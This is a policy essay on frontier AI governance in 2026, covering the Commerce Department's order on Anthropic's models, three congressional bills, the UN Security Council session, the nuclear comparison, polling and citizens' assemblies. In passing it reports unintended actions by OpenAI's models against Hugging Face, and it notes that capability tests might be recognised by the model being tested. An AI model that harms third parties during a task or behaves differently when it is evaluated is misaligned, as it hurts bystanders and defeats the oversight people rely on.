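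The June order would have failed if Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at launch, because people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June. LeCun's audience in Paris could have kept using both models.

If the danger was real, an open release would also have removed the 18 days available to deal with it. The flaw that reportedly alarmed officials, a way around the safeguards, would hardly have mattered, because anyone with the weights can remove safeguards. The government could have acted only before the release, when, by Axios's account, it tried to stop Anthropic and failed.

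## Legislatures, regulators and international bodies

The Commerce Department relied on export controls when it cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because Congress had never passed a law on when officials may block an AI model. Six days later, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

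OpenAI also had to wait for permission that summer, although the government issued no formal order. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded that this formalised government approval of frontier releases, although no statute required OpenAI to seek approval.

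In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They wanted officials to keep reviewing models, but argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that rigorous and predictable review needs a statute, so that companies know the rules and officials can still act quickly against real dangers.

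### Three bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. Six representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not formally joined the new version. Two Democrats and one Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

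All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and judges SAFE the strongest.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a model | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
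| Who approves a release | Nobody, so the developer decides | The government | Nobody routinely, but the model must meet government standards |
| What the government can block | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Any covered release without approval | Unacceptably dangerous releases, and capabilities that grow faster than it allows |
| Likely effect on open weights | A new risk report when a developer publishes them | Approval before publication | Government standards first, and possible liability afterwards |

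The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. It would not cover the hypothetical model in the discussion of safety tests, which took $1.8 \times 10^{25}$. The regulator could raise the $10^{26}$ threshold but not lower it, which is odd because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

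Only the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the company and the regulator at least every six months. If the verifier recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The government could fine a company for failing to respond, but the text doesn't require it to make the changes.

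In this text, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Two thousand separate break-ins costing $1 million each would not qualify, even though the total damage would be $2 billion.

Developers could still publish weights. The text gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", for which a developer must publish a new report, including its risk assessments, no later than the release. The developer would not have to wait for anyone to read the report. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in similar form from sources other than AI models. That makes it harder for a developer to justify a dangerous release by pointing to a competitor's slightly weaker model, although the developer might still be able to make that argument using a separate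 reference to help "that is not publicly available".

Hashim and colleagues describe no special rule for open weights in the other two bills, so any effect on open releases would have to come from the bills' general powers. Under MONITOR, the government would decide before publication, when a refusal can still keep the weights from spreading. Officials would probably be stricter with open weights than with closed models, because they could not correct a mistake later. They would also have good reason to refuse if they expected blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful model.

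SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as those OpenAI's models took against Hugging Face. Its effect on open models would depend largely on whether developers remain liable for copies that other people run. If they do, few companies would dare to publish weights, and the fight over California's SB 1047 would start again. Otherwise, the rule would hardly affect open models after their release. In either case, liability for unintended actions would do little about the misuse that critics of open weights fear most, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank intends the result.

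### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

If the emergency powers in the July text had governed the order against Anthropic, the Commerce Secretary could have issued a provisional order at once, lasting up to 45 days, if he thought Mythos 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He would have had to send Congress the order and its preliminary basis within three days. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, where the department would have had to produce the information it relied on and show that the evidence was adequate. A final order would have lasted 90 days, and the Secretary could have renewed it only on new findings.

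The real order lasted 18 days. Under the bill, it could have ended before the hearing, and courts could have reviewed it in that time only on constitutional grounds. But the department would have had to publish its reasons for lifting the order, possibly with redactions, and the public still lacks a clear account of those reasons.

The text also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not use export controls or a supply-chain law instead. It might avoid this limit by describing the danger as less than imminent, but it would then have to defend that description in court.

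An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models distilled from it. But it would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights and had no connection with the developer, even if the government could find them.

### Congress and the states

The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The think tank FAI, which supported the bill, acknowledged that an earlier draft had drawn heavy criticism for overriding state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would similarly give Washington more power and the states less.

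In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks a federal law is worth having only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and more than a dozen other groups instead asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards.

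The states have the stronger argument for now. California has a frontier law in force and Congress does not, so an early federal override could replace a modest rule with a weaker one. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Celeste Maloy, SAFE's Republican sponsor, sees this as an advantage because it lets Utah set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Londono's objection would become more serious if several states demanded incompatible tests of the same model. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of what the groups asked for because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

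### Expertise, speed and capture

Schiff admitted in September that he was "far from an expert" on AI, but he argued for legislating anyway in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Senators have to decide how much risk the public should bear and pay for people who can measure it, but they do not have to test models themselves. A lack of expertise would matter more at the agency doing the measuring. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a compulsory test before release can constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up. It also noted that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. This favours SAFE's approach over the other two.

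Congress is slow. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill they have not passed by then. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after that, the same length of time that separated the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3. SAFE's sponsors have partly allowed for this delay by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately.

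Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backed the July FRONTIER Act, thinks no legislature can write rules that keep pace with AI. He would rather have verifiers compete and answer for "real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. Verifiers can change their tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But the July text protects them from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe, so they would answer mainly to the regulator, which could take away their licence, and Freedman's market would still need that regulator to be capable.

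It would also be open to capture. A handful of developers would hire their own verifiers, who would have reason to be accommodating. The July text's conflict-of-interest rules and annual outside review of the verifiers' independence should help. Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for fees, but they would work beside its staff every day, and some might hope for a job there.

A regulator can also become a tool of the administration that appoints its leaders. Pete Hegseth used a supply-chain law against Anthropic after the company refused his contract terms. A government that must approve every release would have a much simpler way to punish a developer it disliked, because it could just delay approval. Published criteria, deadlines and quick access to a judge therefore matter more under MONITOR than under FRONTIER, which lets a developer go ahead unless the Secretary acts.

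### The Security Council session

On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting at which Dario Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, spoke, Delangue by video. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei called badly managed AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole", and that Altman said people could lose control of the future to AI. Both asked governments to set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from ending up with one company or country. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common testing standards.

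Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the executives were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and that they were right. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he promised to use the position to seek a single set of global safety standards.

Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He invited allies to share in the benefits of American technology. His statement does not rule out narrower arrangements between governments, such as the hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China are planning.

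China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", and called on countries to promote open-source models. This suits China, whose companies lead in downloadable models. It would also benefit other countries, since nobody can switch off weights they already hold. Fu was offering these countries a choice of models, but neither he nor Kratsios offered them a say in what developers may build.

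The UN Security Council has more legal power than any other international body because it can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all of them to ban terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could in principle do something similar for AI models that help people make such weapons. But the United States and China can each veto any such resolution, so the American position rules one out for now. CSIS had already observed that international meetings on AI had moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

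On 30 October Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). This fits the companies' record well, since they have signed statements of principle since 2023 that no outside body can enforce. It fits governments less well because some of the principles are still in dispute. Leo also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, but the Pentagon had spent much of the year fighting a supplier that refused to allow weapons without such oversight. An institution would have to settle such disputes before it could apply the principles.

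### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that two non-profit AI policy groups helped to organise. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which development could move faster than society's ability to understand or control the results. They therefore wanted an international effort, with American support, before competition made slowing down impossible.

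Scott objects that such an effort could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules meant to restrain them. He has a point about defining the dangers, since inspectors could hardly tell without a laboratory's help whether it had automated its research. Many of the signatories also presumably own shares in their employers, so they may benefit from a slowdown that keeps newer competitors behind.

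Companies can supply the facts regulators need without being entitled to write the rules, just as firms give tax inspectors their accounts but don't set their own tax rates. The SAFE draft shows how a government could separate these roles. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

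Choosing what to limit is difficult. Suppose CAISI lets a company increase its computing power by 50% a year, and the company's researchers also double the efficiency of their methods each year. The company can then do the equivalent of

$$1.5 \times 2 = 3$$

times as much training each year, and 9 times as much after two. If AI systems doing the research raise efficiency fivefold instead, the figure after two years is about 56. A limit on computing power is easy to check but becomes looser as methods improve, while a limit on capabilities depends on tests that a model might recognise. And if only American companies obey either limit, they mostly give up their lead, which is why the letter asked for an international effort.

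### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, told the Security Council that countries must now regulate AI as they once regulated the atom. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Inspection works because the material is scarce, hard to make and possible to measure. Inspectors assume that a country might be able to build a bomb with 8 kilograms of plutonium, so they look for missing kilograms.

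Someone who takes model weights copies them, and the original stays in place. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An inspector can count the copies a company admits to but cannot show that no others exist. Once a developer has published the weights, there is nothing left to safeguard.

The comparison works much better for the machines that train frontier models. These machines fill data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and their specialised chips come from very few manufacturers. Governments can find the sites through satellite images, power contracts and sales records, and inspectors could count the chips. An international agency would therefore have a reasonable chance of overseeing the training of new frontier models, though it would have almost no chance of overseeing how people use existing ones.

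Inspectors who find a data centre still have to establish what it is used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb, but they can take a sample and measure how enriched it is. AI inspectors would need access to a company's records, or monitoring devices that the company could not tamper with. Developers could also spread training over many smaller sites, as Project Tapestry's partners have done with small models.

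An AI treaty could repeat the delay and unfairness of the nuclear treaty, which came 23 years after the first bomb and let five countries keep their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty that preserved today's positions would favour the United States and China, and the rest of the world might see it as the hegemony Fu complained about. China would also have to accept restrictions. If inspectors found a new Chinese model too dangerous to publish, its developer would have to keep the weights private, contrary to the policy Fu had just recommended to every other country.

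## What researchers and the public want

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but only people who agreed with the letter had a reason to sign it, so the signatures do not show what most of the field thinks. Speeches by famous researchers such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton do not show this either. Surveys are better evidence, though they have covered the speed of AI development much more thoroughly than the release of model weights.

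### What researchers say

In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and they published the results in 2021. Fewer than one in five of those invited took part. OpenAI was still holding back the full version of GPT-2 at the time of the survey, and most respondents agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook.

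Americans, by contrast, trusted the military and university researchers most to develop AI, according to a 2020 study described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. They also trusted technology companies more than civilian government institutions.

Newer surveys of researchers mostly cover other questions. Tech Brew (2025) reported on one that compared AI researchers with the British public. Among researchers in industry, 25% thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the public. Academics were even more likely than the public to want companies to ask creators' permission. Researchers' views therefore seem to depend partly on their employer, and a survey that recruits mainly from companies could misrepresent the profession. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving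 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, more than half worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much, as did almost the same share of the public. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found near-unanimous agreement among foreign policy experts that governments were failing to keep pace and that AI laboratories were gaining power.

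Nobody appears to have recently surveyed a representative sample of AI researchers about open weights. The closest substitute is an online poll of AI experts on the site YouCongress, which Björkegren mentions in his study of bond markets. The experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". Even a clear result would have been little guide to their views on ordinary open models, because someone could support that ban and still want companies to publish everything less dangerous.

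### Five polls and a pause

Pollsters have asked the American public about AI much more often. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 and includes their wording.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
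| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should US AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should they stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
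| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

A Wall Street Journal poll found that 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that 63% also favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Because the 63% figure covers both kinds of pause, it may include people who object only to the noise and electricity demand of a data centre near their home, and not to AI research.

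None of the questions in the table is about open weights. A person who wants companies to slow down might favour open models because they weaken those companies, or oppose open models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### What wording does

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place within about a week of each other, and their results differ by 22 percentage points. Their margins of error are 2.5 and 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is roughly

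$$\sqrt{2.5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.3$$

so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The likeliest explanation is that Quinnipiac attached a reason and an end point to slowing down, while CBS simply asked about speed. The two pollsters also recruit people differently, which may account for some of it.

The options a poll offers matter just as much. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's 10–11 June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Voters preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Many people who support a pause in a poll may therefore prefer rules, and choose the pause only when rules aren't an option.

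The institute found a similar effect with local data centres. Support for an identically worded ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with safeguards. However, the second alternative also included job protections such as retraining, so safety rules may not explain the whole drop.

Results also depend on whether respondents compare AI with other issues. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. But AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about in September, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

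### What people know about AI

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. But people also need some idea of how much the government regulates AI now to judge whether it regulates too little.

In the same Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done "too little". A June poll of 2,585 people for The Center Square put the share of registered voters who saw too little regulation at only 45%, with 23% saying the amount was about right and 13% too much. That leaves 19% who gave none of those answers. Without them, the 45% becomes

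$$\frac{45}{45 + 23 + 13} \approx 56\%$$

which closes about half of the gap. A pollster who lets people say they don't know will usually report smaller majorities than one who presses them for an answer.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, and many chose neutral answers. About 37% neither agreed nor disagreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong. Asked whether a well-written prompt guarantees a truthful answer, 18% wrongly agreed and 31% chose the neutral option. These respondents' views on AI policy could change quickly once they learn more or hear a good argument.

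The polls are still useful where different questions get similar answers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. None of these polls found a majority who wanted less, and *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) found that people in six countries did not favour deregulation either. There is therefore much stronger evidence that Americans want more regulation than that 63% of them want a pause.

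### Whom people want in charge

Most American voters seem to want government to regulate AI, but they are divided over which part of government should do it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 61% chose some part of government, with 26% choosing state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The technology industry got 28%, more than any single part of government. Six months later, when the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, they preferred government-led ones by 62% to 24%.

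The public's preference between the states and the federal government is less clear. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that voters trust states over the federal government by more than three to one. In the Fox poll, the two federal options together received 35%, compared with 26% for the states.

Researchers can reduce the influence of any single question by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary regulators that differ in several ways at once. They can then estimate from many choices how much each feature matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method and found that even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government to private authority. People who trusted the United Nations preferred international regulation only slightly more strongly than others did.

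Distrust of the companies probably explains part of this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in American data from 2023 that people with less trust in AI companies were more likely to support regulation. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

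But people who want executives to have less power over AI do not necessarily want to make the decisions themselves. Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts most to regulate AI. Gold reported that voters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. However, few people will side with billionaires in that comparison, and a new political organisation, Who Decides, commissioned the poll.

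### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people time to study a question before they answer it. Organisers invite thousands of people at random. They then draw a smaller group from those who accept, so that it resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups with a moderator, and vote on recommendations.

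Choosing members by lottery makes it hard for a company or a party to fill an assembly with its supporters, but an assembly is too small to include everyone's views. A random assembly of 100 has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 1% of the population. People who accept the invitation may also differ from those who refuse in ways that matching by age and region does not correct.

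Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, cite nearly 600 cases from a 20-year period in which randomly chosen people deliberated. The best known are the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to referendums that changed the constitution. Landemore and her co-authors propose a global assembly to draw up a bill of rights for the AI age, and local assemblies to turn it into policy. They want the United Nations to commission the process, which they see as the most likely source of worldwide legitimacy.

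### Two experiments by AI companies

In a 2023 experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. In Anthropic's training method, a model judges and revises answers according to its constitution, a list of written principles, so changing the list changes how the model behaves.

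Participants used Polis, an online platform that Taiwan had used for public consultations. They saw short statements about how an AI should behave, voted to agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and can then look for statements that every group supports. In simplified form, if $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees with a statement, its score is

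$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g p_g$$

Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and another 20%. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group support a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so it ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it. This scoring protects minorities, but it favours statements that offend nobody, and there may be none on a hard choice such as whether to publish a model's weights.

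The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's. They trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. This was good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse.

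The experiment had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's products. When the company launched Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights.

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and Landemore advised the programme. One winning team used a language model to condense 100 people's opinions on personalised chatbots into five statements, and 93 of those people felt mostly or perfectly represented by the statements. Another winning team asked 500 Americans which values a chatbot should follow on divisive subjects such as abortion.

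OpenAI reported in January 2024 that the teams had found that public views changed often and had struggled to reach people with poor internet access. It set up a team to continue the work. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some of the passages they disagreed with.

Neither company asked participants whether it should train a more capable model or publish the weights of an existing one.

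### Why the people affected should decide

The argument for giving the public more than this has four premises:

1. AI will greatly affect nearly everyone, including people who never use it.
2. People should have a say in decisions that affect them this much.
3. Markets and ordinary elections do not give them enough of one.
4. A workable procedure could.

The first premise is hard to deny, since many AI executives assert it. The second has wider consequences than most of its American supporters acknowledge. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 affected people in every country where someone could download the model. If being affected gives people a say, Americans should have had one in that release, and Indians and Nigerians should have one in what Anthropic builds. Landemore and her co-authors accept this, but a global assembly could not bind the United States or China against their will.

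The third premise gets some support from the poll in which AI ranked last. People vote for a candidate for many reasons, so an election can leave politicians with little idea of what the public wants on AI. Campaign spending can make this worse. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, ran for Congress in 2026 on that record. According to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026), a group funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $7.6 million against him, while a group that received $20 million from Anthropic spent money supporting him. Bores lost, but the race involved other candidates and issues, so his defeat doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation.

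Most objections concern the fourth premise. The obvious one is that voters don't know enough, which Eom and colleagues' results partly support. But many decisions about AI combine a technical question with a question of values, and experts have no special authority on values. For example, the testing procedure from Concordia AI and Z.ai does not set the score on hacking tests that should keep a model's weights private. A hundred people with a few weekends to study the evidence could give a sensible answer.

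Eom and colleagues' respondents seem to want both the science and the public's values to inform AI policy. On average, they thought 57% of future public debate should focus on the science and 42% on values. An assembly still leaves everyone outside it uninformed, and whoever picks the expert witnesses can influence the outcome. Opposing sides could each choose some of the witnesses, as lawyers do at a trial.

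Consultation may also change nothing if the people consulted have no power. Lovely makes this criticism of Collective Constitutional AI, and he seems largely right, since 38,000 votes led to only one new principle. Governments can also reject what citizens propose. In 2019 France convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened others. Ireland's assemblies had no power to make law either, but they succeeded because parliament put their recommendations to a referendum, which gave people who had not taken part a reason to accept the result.

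A government could give an AI assembly some power without letting it write laws, by requiring the regulator either to adopt the assembly's recommendation on open weights or to explain publicly, within a fixed time, why it had not. That would be weaker than a binding vote but stronger than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has offered. Austin says any governing body must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She uses that standard to criticise the companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which copies the self-regulation of American stockbrokers but has no equivalent of the federal agency that supervises the brokers' regulator.

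The third objection is that real public power would be dangerous. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "the will of the people" is usually a temporary coalition whose representatives can force everyone else to obey. He says free societies leave most questions to individuals, businesses, churches and families, so people who disagree can each go their own way. In his view, if society must approve the purposes of innovation in advance, inventors can pursue only what politicians and officials already consider desirable. He cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example.

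This is a strong argument against letting a majority decide what AI is *for*. Few people in 2015 would have voted to spend billions on predicting the next word. The argument is much weaker when the decision is about harm to others. One person can have a cautious chatbot and another a rude one, but they cannot choose separately whether a stranger can download a model that helps start an epidemic. McGarry grants that public policy must settle some questions with one answer for everyone. An assembly limited to such questions would leave most innovation alone, though governments might not respect the limit.

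### The argument in late 2026

Bores launched Who Decides in September 2026 to "give the American people a say in how AI develops". It had raised $10 million, hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, and planned to work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states. Gioino said only Democrats had contacted him so far, although he was open to others. A campaign like this can make AI an election issue, but the representatives voters elect would still decide the details.

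In November, after Dario Amodei had insisted that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, Lovely asked him whether any public would allow AI systems to build their own successors if asked in a citizens' assembly or a Brexit-scale referendum. On 30 November, *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) presented Amodei as explaining why voters should not decide AI's future, despite his concerns about concentrated power. These descriptions can be reconciled, because Amodei wants elected governments to oversee AI companies, and he can want that while opposing a direct vote on whether to build the technology. Most democracies leave decisions on medicines and nuclear power to representatives and the agencies they set up.

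Lovely also claims that nobody would vote for AI if they had the chance, which is broader than the polls support. Only 12% told CBS that companies should stop development. Roughly a quarter of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and about half disagreed. But those questions did not describe AI as Amodei has, as a general substitute for human labour, and support for AI might be lower if they did. Lovely's claim is more plausible for systems that surpass people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

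Even that answer is conditional, and a referendum would have to turn it into a choice between fixed options. The result would depend heavily on which options the ballot offered, as the institute's results on a temporary ban showed. Whoever wrote the question could therefore influence the outcome as much as the voters could, and an assembly chosen by lot might be more useful for drafting the ballot than for replacing it.
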